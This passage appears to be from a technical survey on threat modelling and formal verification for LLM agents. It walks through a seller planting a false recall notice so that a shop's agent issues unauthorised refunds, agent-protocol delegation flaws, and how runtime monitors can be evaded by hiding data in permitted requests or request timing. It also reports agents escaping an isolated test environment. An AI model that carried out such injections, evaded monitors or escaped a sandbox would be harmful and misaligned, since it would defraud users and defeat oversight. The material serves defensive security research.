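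Santra and colleagues ran ACaM on 43 real agents, 24 of which they had annotated by hand. On those 24, it recovered the capabilities with a macro-F1 of 98.3%. F1 combines precision (the share of reported capabilities that are real) with recall (the share of real capabilities that ACaM reports), and the macro average weights every category equally, however rare. They also planted leaks that ran through several tools. ACaM scored an average of 0.980 at reconstructing these leaks, compared with 0.903 for the best method using only a language model and at most 0.342 for methods using only program analysis.

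In the 43 unmodified agents, ACaM found 123 paths to code execution or exposed credentials, and the researchers confirmed by hand that all of them exist in the code. They built working exploits for ten of the more serious findings. A path in the code doesn't show that a model would ever make the necessary calls in the right order, so this analysis can supplement a security test but not replace it.

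The 98.3% applies only to code that the analysis could read. ACaM handles Python source, but not remote services with private code or deliberately obscured code. It marks anything it can't resolve as UNKNOWN instead of treating it as safe. The shop's file should do the same if, for example, an outside payment company runs the refund tool. Even with a high average, the analysis can miss a serious capability, such as one that moves money.

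### Enforcing the limits during the run

Testers can still break the rules in an accurate file unless the attacking program is given only the operations that the file permits. GreyZone enforces its rules this way. In one scenario, an outside seller tries to get a buyer's agent to email the seller the customer's data. The attacking service gets a function, `review_product`, that submits a review through the shop software's normal interface with a seller's permissions. It cannot call the functions that reset the shop and inspect the outcome, because those need administrator access. GreyZone also limits the attacker to one injection in an indirect attack and ten turns in a direct one.

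An attacker confined in this way can't edit an order record even by accident. But the interface restricts only the actions that go through it. In the same scenario, GreyZone's own software makes the review public before the agent looks at it. In a shop that moderates reviews, an employee might have deleted it first. The test therefore assumes no moderation, and a reader can't see this assumption in the attacker's permissions.

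Boisvert and colleagues' three-field configuration also doesn't record what the attacker knows. The attacking model in DoomArena can load a description of the agent's tools from a separate file, along with examples of attacks that worked or failed before, but the configuration is the same whether or not it has this help.

In *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026) work out mathematically what enforcement can guarantee. In their example, the agent is the tester. A security firm uses it to look for weaknesses in a client's websites, and it must not attack anyone else's. The firm's instructions allow it to test subdomains of example.com using only GET and HEAD requests, which normally read data without changing it. It may make up to 10,000 requests and report only to the operator's dashboard.

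A contract C expresses these instructions as a scope S, sets of allowed and forbidden effects, a budget B and a disclosure policy D. Before each event e, a monitor checks five conditions against the trace τ of earlier events:

- The target is in scope: S(target(e)).
- The contract allows this kind of effect.
- The contract does not forbid it. (A prohibition overrides a permission.)
- Every limited resource r stays within budget: costᵣ(e) + Σ costᵣ(e′) ≤ B(r), where the sum runs over the earlier events e′ in τ.
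- For every declared flow of data of class c to destination s, the policy permits it: D(c, s).

Suppose the agent requests a page from api.example.com, and the site redirects it to admin.example-corp.com. The first request is in scope, but the monitor blocks the redirected one because example-corp.com is a different domain. The monitor also blocks an attempt to log in with a POST request. If hidden instructions on a page lead the agent to try to send its findings to evil.com, the monitor blocks that too, without needing to detect the injection.

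The main theorem covers every finite sequence P of events that the agent might propose. If Run_C(P) is the part that the monitor lets through, then

Run_C(P) ⊨ C

which means that everything that actually happens satisfies the contract. The proof is a short induction. An empty trace violates nothing, and each step either adds an event that met all five conditions or adds no event at all. The proof checker Lean has verified it. Since the proof assumes nothing about the model's behaviour, the guarantee holds even for an agent that an attacker has completely taken over.

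The theorem assumes that every relevant effect reaches the monitor before it happens, with a correct description, and does not happen if the monitor refuses it. A tool with its own internet connection would void the guarantee. The theorem also does not establish that the contract is correct, so if someone enters the wrong domain, the monitor will enforce it.

The theorem doesn't cover some leaks. The monitor doesn't inspect the contents of a permitted request, so the agent could hide stolen data there. It could also encode the data in the timing of its requests. In the worked example, event descriptions omit the path within a site, so the contract can't permit api.example.com/users while forbidding api.example.com/admin.

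The same conditions would work for the kettle seller. The seller's scope is its own listing, its only allowed effect is an edit to the description, and its budget is ten edits. A monitor would therefore block an edit to an order record or an eleventh edit to the listing.

David and colleagues also define when one contract refines another. The stricter contract must have a scope, permissions, budgets and disclosure policy that are no wider, and it must forbid at least as much. Both contracts must measure resource use and data flows in the same way, and the stricter one must track every resource that the looser one does. They prove that any trace that satisfies the stricter contract also satisfies the looser one. A program could use this to compare attackers. A seller who can make fifty edits across the whole catalogue can do everything that a seller with ten edits to one listing can, so any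 attack that works for the weaker seller also works for the stronger one. Many pairs can't be ranked this way, such as a seller with ten edits anywhere in the catalogue and a seller with fifty edits to one listing. The contracts also have no field for an attacker's knowledge, so a program can rank two sellers only if they know the same things.

### Auditing the record afterwards

An audit compares the record of a finished run with the threat model file. It can detect violations that enforcement failed to prevent, for instance because of a misconfigured monitor.

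VERA's records are well suited to this. For each run, Feng and colleagues keep the attack plan with its threat-model settings, a log of tool calls, the full conversation and the program that tested for success. In the setting where the attacker controls only the user's messages, the two versions of each tool result in the log must always match:

f̃ᵢⱼ = fᵢⱼ

Let fᵢⱼ be the true result of call j in turn i, and f̃ᵢⱼ what the agent received. If the attacker may only add text after a result, f̃ᵢⱼ must begin with fᵢⱼ. A few lines of code could check this for every run in the dataset and find any filed under the wrong setting.

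The audit would still miss a change made before the gateway fetched the data. If a tester edited an order record directly in the database, the log would show the altered record as the true result. To find that edit, an auditor would need the database's history, or at least a copy of its starting state to compare with.

VERA's verdicts are harder to audit than the attacker's access. Its success tests can query the simulated services while they are running, so the saved files may not be enough to repeat a test later. The software uses the test to confirm every success the attacking program reports, which keeps false claims out of the results. It skips the test when the program reports failure. This saves work, but any successful attack that the program failed to detect is recorded as a failure.

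Some benchmarks don't allow outside audits. Dingeto and Leeney run AgentRedBench's official scenarios themselves and return only success rates and, on request, the verdict for each scenario. They never release the attack texts or transcripts, because these could end up in the training data of future models. Each version of the benchmark is permanent, so results from the same version are based on the same scenarios, but only the maintainers can check whether the attacker stayed within its limits. Keeping the attacks out of training data conflicts with letting outsiders audit them, and an independent auditor with confidential access might be the best compromise.

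### What five frameworks record

None of the published frameworks discussed so far has all the fields in the shop's file. The table shows how five of them express the main fields, according to the schemas and code printed in their papers. "Text" means a field that holds ordinary language, and "prose" means a description that appears only in the paper.

| Framework | What the attacker can write | What it knows | Budget | Goal | Success test |
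|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Data: placeholders | Code of each attack | No field | Text | Code |
| DoomArena | Data: name of a component | Separate file on tools; text | No field | Text for the attacking model | Code |
| AgentRedBench | Prose | Prose | Data, but optional | Text | Text, for a judge model |
| GreyZone | Code: functions it may call | Prose | Limits in each scenario | Text | Code |
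| VERA | Data: setting and gateway rules | Prose | Turn limit for the study | Text | Code |

AgentRedBench's field `allowed_connectors` lists the services that the agent may use, which are Gmail and Slack in the printed example. The attack presumably arrives in an email, since the user asks the agent to reply to one, but no field states this. A program that collected access data from several benchmarks could easily record the listed services as ones the attacker can write to.

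Knowledge is the least developed column. Debenedetti and colleagues let each attack in AgentDojo make its own assumptions, such as knowing the user's name, and a reader has to find them in the attack's code. This may be partly because limits on knowledge are hard to enforce. Testers can control which files an attacking model receives, but not what it learned in training, and a recent model may well have been trained on text about AgentDojo. The file can at least name the attacking model, so a reader can judge how likely such prior knowledge is.

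### A valid file can describe the wrong attacker

A test can pass all of these checks and still model the wrong attacker. Suppose sellers can upload product photos as well as descriptions, and the agent reads any text in the photos. If nobody thought of the photos, the file lists only the description, the attacker edits only the description, and the audit finds no violation. The test might correctly measure a 0% attack success rate for that attacker, but a real seller could still get the refund by printing a false recall notice on a photo of a kettle.

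The checks compare the file with the agent's components and the record of the run, but not with the people who might attack the shop. Code analysis can help, because it could show that the catalogue search returns images, but it can't determine whether sellers are more dangerous than customers or whether anybody would bother to try ten times. The shop has to judge both from evidence such as past fraud and what a rival stands to gain. A precise file can make a bad judgment harder to notice, because a long list of passed checks looks like evidence that somebody chose the right attacker.

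Writing the threat model in a file does make such mistakes easier to correct. Once an employee points out that the photos are missing, the testers can add `own_listing.photos` to `can_write` and find every earlier result that used a threat model without it.

### The boundary of the test environment

The shop's file also relies on an unstated assumption that the agent will stay inside the test. The evaluator METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that OpenAI agents in a supposedly isolated cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. The threat model should therefore declare the isolation of the test environment as an assumption.

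For the shop, this takes a few more lines:

```
environment:
  reachable_hosts: [test-shop, test-payments]
  credentials: test accounts only, expire after one hour
  emergency_stop: tested 2026-12-01
```

Before each run, a program can partly check that the test environment is isolated from outside networks by trying to reach an outside address from inside it and confirming that the attempt fails. This would reveal an open connection, but not a weakness that an agent would find only by searching persistently.

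The Australian Signals Directorate recommends similar precautions in *Securing AI testing environments* (November 2026). The guidance covers tests in which agents can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, and tests with the model's safeguards reduced or switched off. It advises organisations to use threat modelling to work out how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. It also advises them to limit the agent's permissions, give it short-lived credentials that they can revoke quickly, and rehearse an emergency shutdown. It warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, so an instruction to stay inside the test environment would not be enough to justify the `reachable_hosts` line.

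The guidance is mainly about tests of hacking ability, which are much riskier than a test of a shop's support agent. But the shop's agent can issue refunds, so if someone connects the test to the real payment system by mistake, every successful attack will pay out real money.

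## Model checking agent protocols against a formal attacker

A search for routes from a seller's listing to the shop's payments ignores the order of events. Some faults appear only when ordinary steps happen in a particular order, and the number of possible orders grows quickly once agents delegate work to one another. Model checking searches all of them automatically. It works on a formal description of the system, so it doesn't require running a language model.

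### Two agents and one permission

Suppose the shop's support agent can pass work to a returns agent, which belongs to a courier company and inspects the parcels that customers send back. The support agent has permission to issue refunds and can delegate that permission to the returns agent. The shop can withdraw the support agent's permission at any time. Let P be the set of permissions that the support agent holds, and D the set that it has delegated:

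```
start:      P = {refund}, D = {}
delegate:   if refund is in P, set D = {refund}
withdraw:   set P = {}
invariant:  D ⊆ P
```

A state is one combination of values for P and D, so this model has four possible states. Only the steps `delegate` and `withdraw` can change the state. An invariant is a rule that must hold in every state the system can reach. The invariant here requires the delegated permissions to be a subset of the delegator's own.

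The checker begins at the start state and tries every allowed step, then every step from each new state, until it finds a broken rule or runs out of new states. Here it finds a violation after two steps:

| Step | P | D | Is D ⊆ P? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | {refund} | {} | Yes |
| `delegate` | {refund} | {refund} | Yes |
| `withdraw` | {} | {refund} | No |

Such a sequence is called a counterexample. Both steps are legitimate, yet the returns agent can still issue refunds after the shop has withdrawn the permission from the agent that delegated it. A tester who tried delegation and withdrawal in separate runs would miss the fault. If `withdraw` also emptied D, the checker would examine all three reachable states and find that each obeys the rule, which would prove that the repaired model obeys it.

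*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) gives the general form as M ⊨ φ, meaning that the model M satisfies the property φ. In a model of a real agent, a state would include the task, the memory and the history of tool calls.

The subset rule extends to chains of any length. If agent 1 delegates to agent 2, which delegates to agent 3, and so on, then obeying the rule at each link gives

capₖ ⊆ capₖ₋₁ ⊆ … ⊆ cap₁

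where capᵢ is the set of permissions of agent i. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proves this by induction on the length of the chain. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves a similar theorem on the condition that an enforcement point verifies every link. It compares each link with a grant that the owner can change or revoke while the delegated work is under way. That matters in our example, where the delegation was valid when the support agent made it and a check at that moment would have passed.

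The rule doesn't cover every misuse of delegation. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) describes an agent that cannot use a sensitive tool itself, so it gives an innocent-sounding task to another agent that can. Neither agent passes a permission to the other, and the subset rule holds throughout. The returns agent could do this by asking the support agent to "settle" an order that deserves no refund.

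### From a specification to a model

A real protocol comes as pages of prose rather than four lines of code. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *AgentRFC*, published in March, turned five agent protocols into models. The best known are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), through which agents use tools, and Agent-to-Agent (A2A), through which they delegate tasks to one another. The method has six steps:

1. Collect the specifications, schemas, examples and reference software, and rank them by authority. Where two sources conflict, record an ambiguity.
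2. Extract every clause that affects behaviour or trust. Note whom it binds, where it comes from, and whether it says MUST, SHOULD or MAY. For MCP, this produced 37 clauses from eight documents.
3. Convert the clauses into typed records (an "intermediate representation"). The record of a step names the actor, the trigger, the preconditions and the changes to the state.
4. Compile the records into TLA+, a formal language that describes a system by its states and steps.
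5. Run the model checker TLC once for each invariant. TLC stops at the first violation, so a single run on all of them would hide the rest.
6. Replay the counterexamples as calls to real software.

The third step also labels each record as a Protocol, Environment or Adversary action. A Protocol action is one that the specification allows, an Environment action is an accident such as an expired credential, and an Adversary action is something the attacker does. A record for the shop's returns agent might read:

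```
actor: returns_agent
trigger: another agent asks for help with refunds
preconditions: returns_agent has received refund
state_writes: delegation[returns_agent][other] = {refund}
kind: Adversary
```

In TLA+, the whole model has the form

Spec ≜ Init ∧ □[Next]_vars

Init describes the start state, and Next describes the allowed steps. The box □ means "always", so the formula requires every step to satisfy Next or leave the variables unchanged.

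The labels make a counterexample much easier to interpret. In one MCP trace, a session opens and closes but its credential stays valid. No Adversary action occurs, so the fault can occur without an attacker. In an A2A trace, one agent delegates a permission to a second, and an Adversary action then passes it on beyond what the second agent originally held.

The A2A trace breaks Zheng and Zhang's version of the subset rule, which applies to every pair of different agents a and b:

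delegation[a][b] ⊆ original_caps[a]

Read literally, this compares a delegation with the delegator's original permissions. It therefore wouldn't catch our shop's fault, because the support agent originally had the refund permission. It would also forbid the returns agent from passing on a permission it had properly received, which the chain rule allows. A shop might want either rule, but a verdict on "delegation" depends on which one the modeller wrote.

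### An attacker with three extra powers

Zheng and Zhang's attacker controls the network, like Dolev and Yao's saboteur. It has three more powers that suit language models:

- Prompt injection: it can put instructions in a tool's output.
- Capability inflation: it can forge or exaggerate the list of things that a tool or agent says it can do.
- Delegation amplification: it can pass on more authority than it received.

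These additions probably matter more than control of the network, which is less useful to an attacker when connections are encrypted. Zheng and Zhang judge transport security to be the only layer that the protocols consistently cover.

Giving the attacker the third power comes close to assuming the result. The attacker may amplify delegation, and the rule forbids amplified delegation, so TLC will find a violation unless the specification contains something that prevents it. The extracted clauses already show that A2A contains no such protection. A follow-up paper, *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026), responds that a trace shows the bad state is reachable, which a missing clause does not, and that the trace can also serve as a test script. That is a fair defence, but it makes the model checker more useful for generating tests than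 for discovering missing protections.

### What the 33 violations show

Zheng and Zhang checked the protocols against 11 principles and report 33 violations at the level of the specifications, out of 55 possible pairs of protocol and principle. Some of those pairs don't apply, and the 33 include two very different kinds of violation. Some violations break the protocol's own rules. For example, the MCP specification requires servers to sanitise tool outputs, but the reference software did not. Others break only the researchers' rules. The A2A specification, for instance, does not address limits on delegation, and the researchers suggest presenting such a finding to the protocol's maintainers as a feature request.

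The models had only two or three agents and two capabilities, which weakens the passes much more than the failures. A violation found with two agents can also occur in a larger system that allows the same steps, but a rule that holds for three agents could fail with four.

A trace can also result from a mistake in the model. Zheng and Zhang call this MODEL-FAIL, meaning that the formal description contained an assumption the sources don't support. Our toy example would belong in this category if the shop's real software already cancelled delegated permissions on withdrawal. Such errors could easily arise with Zheng and Zhang's audit principle, which requires at least as many log entries as messages in every reachable state. If a model treats sending a message and logging it as separate steps, even a system that logs everything will break the rule between the two. A separate category, AMBIGUITY-FAIL,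 covers traces that depend on how one reads an unclear passage.

The extraction relied on human interpretation, and the treatment of a third protocol, ANP, suggests that this matters a great deal. In March, Zheng and Zhang called it the Agent Negotiation Protocol and used it as their example of extreme vagueness, with a minimal message format. In June, Zheng and colleagues called it the Agent Network Protocol, gave passing marks to its message format and identity checks, and credited it with the strongest built-in security mechanisms of the five. The documents may have changed, or the March analysis may have relied on the wrong ones. TLC couldn't have detected either, because it checks only the model.

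The March paper reports 42 tests on real software but withholds the detailed findings until the developers have had time to respond. The June paper reports 80 tests and 35 findings, along with 10 passes and 10 pairs that don't apply. Its main table counts 12 findings as confirmed in software, but its summary of the tests lists eight more failures at both levels. Its list of TLC runs on single protocols shows 24 violations, so some of the 35 findings presumably rest on other evidence.

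In the clearest software result, the MCP reference software passed five injected texts through unchanged, which confirms that it doesn't sanitise tool outputs. The result doesn't show that a model would obey the texts, because Zheng and colleagues model how content affects the protocol and leave out most of what happens inside the language model.

### When two protocols meet

Most shops would use several protocols together. Suppose our support agent reads the kettle listing through MCP, and a bridge program copies the text into an A2A request to the returns agent. The returns agent could then receive the false recall notice in a request from a trusted agent, and might gain authority that nobody meant to give it. The copying might not appear in either protocol's logs.

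Zheng and Zhang built five models of such combinations and wrote 21 invariants for them, of which TLC found 20 to be violated. They say that analysing the protocols one at a time could not reveal any of the 20 violations. That is true of the complete attack path, but analysing each protocol separately does show the weaknesses that make the attack possible. In the example above, MCP lets instructions through and A2A doesn't limit delegation.

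Neither specification describes the bridge, so the researchers had to decide what it does. A violation shows that the two specifications permit an unsafe bridge, but the bridges companies use may still be safe, since a careful engineer might remove the seller's text or require a person to approve new permissions.

The June analysis gives the bridge an explicit "contract" that lists what it may read, write or use. A counterexample then shows which of those powers made the attack possible. Zheng and colleagues checked eight combinations and found violations of 30 of 43 security requirements. Twelve of the 43 are positive controls, such as a check that the bridge doesn't fabricate an authentication.

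For the five combinations that both papers cover, the later one reports 20 violations in 29 checks. The number of violations is the same as in March, but the failure rate fell from 95% to 69% because the list of checks had grown. The failure rate therefore depends more on which checks are listed than on the protocols. Only two of the eight combinations have any evidence from real software. The results for the other six come only from models, because the researchers had no production bridge to test.

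### Attackers who follow the rules

*A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who is a fully authenticated participant in A2A and follows every requirement and recommendation in the specification. It also assumes that all participants have enabled every optional safeguard. A trace counts as a vulnerability only if it violates a security goal stated in the specification and no existing rule prevents it. This largely avoids the objection that the researchers invented the security goals.

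Language models turned the specification into 929 statements and then into a state machine with 37 states and 76 transitions. They also searched it for attacks, and people reviewed the results. Of the 15 distinct candidates that had passed automatic verification, a stage designed to catch false findings, the reviewers confirmed 11. They rejected the other four, more than a quarter, because an existing rule already prevented the attack.

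One confirmed attack exploits the identifier of a stored conversation. A2A ties each task to the client that created it, but doesn't tie conversations to clients. If a second client obtains the identifier, it can start a task in the first client's conversation and receive an answer based on the first client's data. Lotfi and colleagues wrote formal models of three findings, including one about lost identity in delegation chains. Each model had a counterexample with A2A's existing protections and none after the proposed repair. They used the general-purpose tools TLA+ and Alloy instead of tools built around Dolev and Yao's attacker because their own attacker could not control the network.

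The choice of rule also changes the result for capability attestation. A2A passes the June analysis's check, but Lotfi and colleagues report that a malicious agent can advertise skills it doesn't have. The two results are compatible if the check tests only whether a list of capabilities really comes from the agent that published it, as Zheng and Zhang's principle does. A signature can establish that even when a dishonest agent has signed a false list.

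*Towards Tackling Application Logic Flaws through Autonomous Formal-Logic Modeling and Automated Reasoning* (Fang, Liu and Xing, 2026) presents a tool that lets the analyst choose a different attacker for each product. The paper studies smart-home devices, but the idea also applies well to language-model agents. Parties marked as trusted in the threat model must follow the protocol's rules. For an untrusted party, the tool makes the same rules optional, so the checker explores what happens when that party follows, skips or reorders them. Formulas in temporal logic, which can express "next" and "until", limit when the attacker may act. For example, an attacker might be able to act only after the owner presses a button and before the next expected message.

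In one attack on a robot vacuum cleaner, a visitor with brief physical access presses its button to make it accept a new key. Days later, the visitor uses the key over the internet to remove the owner's account. The visitor never controls the network, and an analysis that assumed full network control could make this realistic attack hard to find among many unrealistic ones. A kettle seller is a similar attacker. The seller has a genuine account and narrow powers, and an edit is useful only at particular moments.

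Fang and colleagues found 35 flaws, 30 of them previously unknown, and demonstrated the new ones on real devices. Their language models correctly formalised 96.8% of the protocols' rules, which describe what a system does, but only 64.3% of the security properties, which state what must never happen.

In *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) return to Dolev and Yao's attacker to analyze four agent payment protocols, including AP2. Their tool, Tamarin, can prove properties for any number of simultaneous sessions, so the proofs aren't limited to a small number of participants. A proof search may never finish, although all of theirs did.

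| | Attacker | Rules that count | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and Zhang | Controls the network; injects prompts; inflates capabilities; amplifies delegation | The specifications' and the researchers' own | TLC, with two or three agents |
| Lotfi and colleagues | Participant that obeys every rule | Goals stated in the specification | Language models and human review; formal models for three findings |
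| Fang and colleagues | Chosen for each product | No remote removal of the owner; no unauthorised control | Maude model checker, on generated models |
| Jiang and colleagues | Controls the network; the agent may also misbehave | Questions drawn from the specifications | Tamarin, with any number of sessions |

### A language model that may do anything

Each of these formal models of agent protocols needs a stand-in for the language model, because a checker can't search the states of a neural network with billions of parameters and nobody can write down its rules. The usual solution is to let the agent take any action that the protocol permits, at any time and for any reason. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* calls this embedding the language model as a "non-deterministic oracle".

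Jiang and colleagues do this openly. Their agent may choose the wrong service, change the parameters or repeat a request, whether because of an injection or a reasoning error. In one counterexample, a server records a charge during a payment session, but its reply gets lost. The agent sends the request again, and the server records the charge twice. No step violates the specification, and no change to the language model would reliably fix the problem, because retrying is sensible behaviour. The server should instead remember each request and return the earlier result when the request is repeated.

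A protocol that never delivers anything would trivially pass a check that nothing is delivered without payment, so after each repair Jiang and colleagues also had Tamarin confirm that a legitimate transaction could still succeed. They found 40 previously undocumented problems this way, but they caution that this is not a count of demonstrated vulnerabilities in systems that people use.

The worst-case assumption gives a very strong guarantee. As with David and colleagues' monitor, the guarantee holds whatever the language model does, so it also covers future models. It still depends on the formal model accurately describing the software.

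The drawback is a large number of false alarms. For our support agent, which reads listings and can issue refunds, the checker will find a two-step counterexample in which the agent reads the false recall notice, then refunds the rival's order. It will find this trace whether the real language model follows one such notice in a million or every one it sees, so switching to a far more resistant model would not change the verdict. The shop could pass only by changing something outside the language model, for example by having the payment system check that the customer had asked for the refund.

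Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, tries to remove some of the false alarms while still assuming the worst case, in which the attacker decides which text the language model obeys and when. Noninterference, a traditional rule for secrecy, requires that nothing an outsider sees depends on the user's private data, which rules out many useful agents. For example, a calendar assistant has to reveal some private data to tell people when its user is free.

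Dongol therefore compares the agent with a reference version that has the same plan and safeguards but never obeys untrusted text. An injection counts as a leak only if it reveals something that no input could have made the reference version reveal. For example, an email that tricks the assistant into sending the user's calendar does not cause a leak, because an ordinary meeting request would have made the reference version send the same calendar. The email does cause a leak if it also obtains a password-reset code, which the reference version would not have revealed for any input.

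The main theorem concerns a "fence", which takes tools away from the agent when it first reads untrusted text. If the fence removes every tool that an injection could call and never restores them, then every plan is secure in this relative sense. The theorem assumes that each injection makes a single call, that the model follows injections on a schedule fixed in advance, and that the attacker can observe only limited information. If the agent reads the email before raising the fence, an injected call can run in between. The proof assistant Isabelle/HOL has verified the theory.

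With the fence, the shop's agent would lose `issue_refund` as soon as it opened a seller's listing. That would stop the false recall attack, but a customer who wanted a comparison and a refund in the same conversation would have to start again. Dongol points out that relative security can't detect this kind of loss, because the reference version has the same fence. An agent whose safeguards block every call would therefore satisfy relative security.

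The shop could not use the theory to assess the refund attack anyway. The theory covers information leaks and excludes injections that make an agent cause harm without revealing anything. It also requires a plan that is fixed before the agent reads any untrusted text, but the shop's agent chooses each tool call as it goes.

None of these worst-case methods estimates how often an attack works, as a measured success rate does. Probabilistic model checking can in principle, because it assigns a probability to each step and calculates the chance of reaching a bad state. If the support agent opened the malicious listing in 20% of conversations and obeyed it in 5% of those, the chance of a wrongful refund would be 0.20 × 0.05 = 1% per conversation.

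*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) gets the agent's behaviour from the language model itself. Its tool describes a state to the language model in words, asks it to choose an action, and adds to the formal model only the states that can follow from that action. Storm, a probabilistic model checker, then checks whether the formal model meets a stated safety requirement. This avoids false alarms about actions that the language model never chooses.

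But the method assumes that each decision depends only on the current state, while an agent's decisions usually depend on the whole conversation. The result also applies only to one language model with one way of wording the states, so an update to the model would require a new analysis. A malicious seller makes the analysis much harder because they can write any text that fits in the listing. Each version could change what the agent does, and no tool can test the model on all of them.

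## Applying STRIDE, attack trees and threat catalogues to agents

Someone has to choose an attacker before a protocol can be checked or an agent tested against it. Security engineers usually start by drawing a diagram of the system, then go through a checklist of threats and work out how someone could carry out the worst of them. OWASP's *AI security testing*, from a non-profit that publishes free security guidance, recommends a similar order: testers identify threats and the people behind them before designing attack scenarios. But engineers developed these methods mainly to improve designs, so a tester has to use the results to define the attacker.

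### Drawing the shop's agent

A data-flow diagram has four kinds of element: external entities (people or outside systems), processes (running programs), data stores, and the data flows between them. In our shop, the external entities are customers and sellers. The main process is the support agent, and the data stores are the catalogue, the order records, the payment records and the agent's memory. Five flows matter most:

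| Flow | From | To | Who can influence the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product description | Seller | Catalogue | That seller |
| Question | Customer | Agent | That customer |
| Search result | Catalogue | Agent | Every seller whose listing it includes |
| Refund call | Agent | Payment records | Anyone whose text the agent has read |
| Note | Agent | Memory, and later back to the agent | Anyone whose text the agent has read |

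The engineer then adds trust boundaries. One obvious boundary surrounds everything that runs on the shop's computers. The description and the question cross it, but the search result doesn't, even though it carries the seller's words to the agent. If the engineer instead separates text that the shop wrote from text that others wrote, the search result does cross a boundary. Analysts often examine only the flows that cross a boundary, so with the first choice they could overlook the search result.

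The finished diagram shows a tester where each outsider can write. It also shows which of those places lead to the agent, which the tester needs to know to search for routes to the payments.

### Six categories of threat for one flow

STRIDE is a Microsoft checklist named after the initials of its six threat categories. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen explain STRIDE per element, which applies the categories by type of element. External entities can be subject to spoofing and repudiation. Data flows and data stores can be subject to tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. Processes can be subject to all six. Another version, STRIDE per interaction, considers a flow together with its sender and receiver.

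Looking at the search result in this second way produces a threat in every category:

| Category | Threat from a seller | What a tester could check |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing (posing as someone else) | The listing contains a "notice from the shop's management" | Whether the agent treats the notice as the shop's own |
| Tampering (changing data without permission) | The seller edits a rival's description | Whether the website refuses the edit |
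| Repudiation (denying an action) | The seller deletes the false recall notice and denies having posted it | Whether the log keeps the text that the agent read |
| Information disclosure | The listing tells the agent to search for the customer's address, and the shop shows sellers which search terms customers used | Whether the address reaches the seller |
| Denial of service | An enormous description leaves the agent no room to answer | Whether the customer still gets a comparison |
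| Elevation of privilege (gaining powers one shouldn't have) | The seller, who cannot issue refunds, gets the agent to issue one | Whether a new refund appears in the payment records |

Each row gives the tester a possible attacker goal. Ordinary software tests can cover the tampering and repudiation rows without a language model. The false recall notice would fit under spoofing as well as elevation of privilege, but the test would be the same.

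### An attack tree for an unauthorised refund

STRIDE identifies the refund as a threat without explaining how the seller would get it. An attack tree does this by putting the attacker's goal at the root and breaking it into steps. Under an OR, any one branch is enough. Under an AND, the attacker needs all of them:

```
unauthorised refund
└─ OR
   ├─ seller uses the agent
   │  └─ AND
   │     ├─ A1: text that the seller controls contains an instruction
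   │     ├─ A2: a customer's question leads the agent to that text
   │     ├─ A3: the customer has bought the rival's kettle
   │     ├─ A4: the agent calls issue_refund for that order
   │     └─ A5: the payment system accepts the call
   ├─ customer plants a false returns policy in the agent's memory
   └─ attacker logs in as a member of staff
```

The seller's branch supplies most of a test scenario. A1 defines the attacker's access, and A2 defines the user's task. A3 belongs in the starting state and is easy to overlook. If the test customer has never bought the rival's kettle, there is no order to refund, and every attack fails. Because of A5, the success test should check the payment records instead of the agent's tool calls. The other two branches need their own tests, or their attackers should be listed as excluded.

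The tree also shows that an attack success rate (ASR) normally leaves out how likely A1, A2 and A3 are, because testers arrange those steps in advance and measure only how often A4 and A5 follow. A second shop with the same agent but far more dishonest sellers would therefore have the same ASR but a much higher risk.

The tree doesn't include what the seller knows or how often the seller may try. An engineer can work out some of the relevant knowledge by asking what each step requires. For example, A4 is easier to bring about if the seller knows that the agent can issue refunds, which the shop may well advertise. The attempt budget has to come from facts outside the tree, such as how often the shop lets sellers edit a listing and how soon the staff would notice a false recall. With the knowledge and budget added, the engineer can fill in a threat-model file like the shop's.

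### Two studies of a healthcare assistant

Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, go through the same steps for an assistant that answers medical questions, reads patient records and calls outside tools. They build on their earlier STRIDE-per-element analysis, with eight trust boundaries: user, healthcare platform, external resources, orchestrator (the program that plans tasks and calls tools), language-model interaction, external communication, model management and data logging. They treat every flow that crosses a boundary as a possible attack path and assume flows within a boundary are secure. This rule covers flows to and from a translation service or medical database, because external resources have their own boundary. In our shop, the same rule would miss the search result if the engineer had drawn only one boundary, around the shop's computers.

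The paper presents an attack tree for one goal, interfering in medical procedures. The tree's five branches are prompt injection, mismanaged sessions, orchestration errors, tampering with the model, and interception of web traffic. Nagaraja and Bahsi score each risk by multiplying likelihood by impact, both on a scale from 1 to 5. Likelihood depends on how much clinical knowledge and technical effort the attack requires, so the scores at least reflect the attacker's knowledge. Misdiagnosis of a critical illness gets the highest score, 4 × 5 = 20.

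The 4 and the 5 may not describe the same attacker. The likelihood is high because anyone with ordinary access can type a malicious prompt. But a patient who does this in their own session mainly endangers themselves. To get somebody else misdiagnosed, they would also need something like a stolen session or control of an outside source. The tree includes these routes, but the likelihood score comes from the easiest one. A tester who takes a scenario from such a table should check that the attacker with the easy access can also cause the serious harm.

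In a second paper, *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, the same researchers replace the likelihood scores with part of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard way to rate software flaws. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, calculate the exploitability of each step as

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

where AV is how close the attacker has to get, AC the complexity of the attack, PR the privileges it requires, and UI whether a legitimate user has to do something. An OR takes the highest score among its branches, and an AND takes the lowest. Adding the impact gives a final score out of 10.

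The scores barely distinguish the attacks, since 13 of the 15 branches in the results tables score 7.5. Nagaraja and Bahsi explain that they assumed attackers who can reach the system over a network and face no defences, and that the scores are more useful for comparing the effects of defences. Their explanation is reasonable, but the scores don't help a tester decide which attacker to try first.

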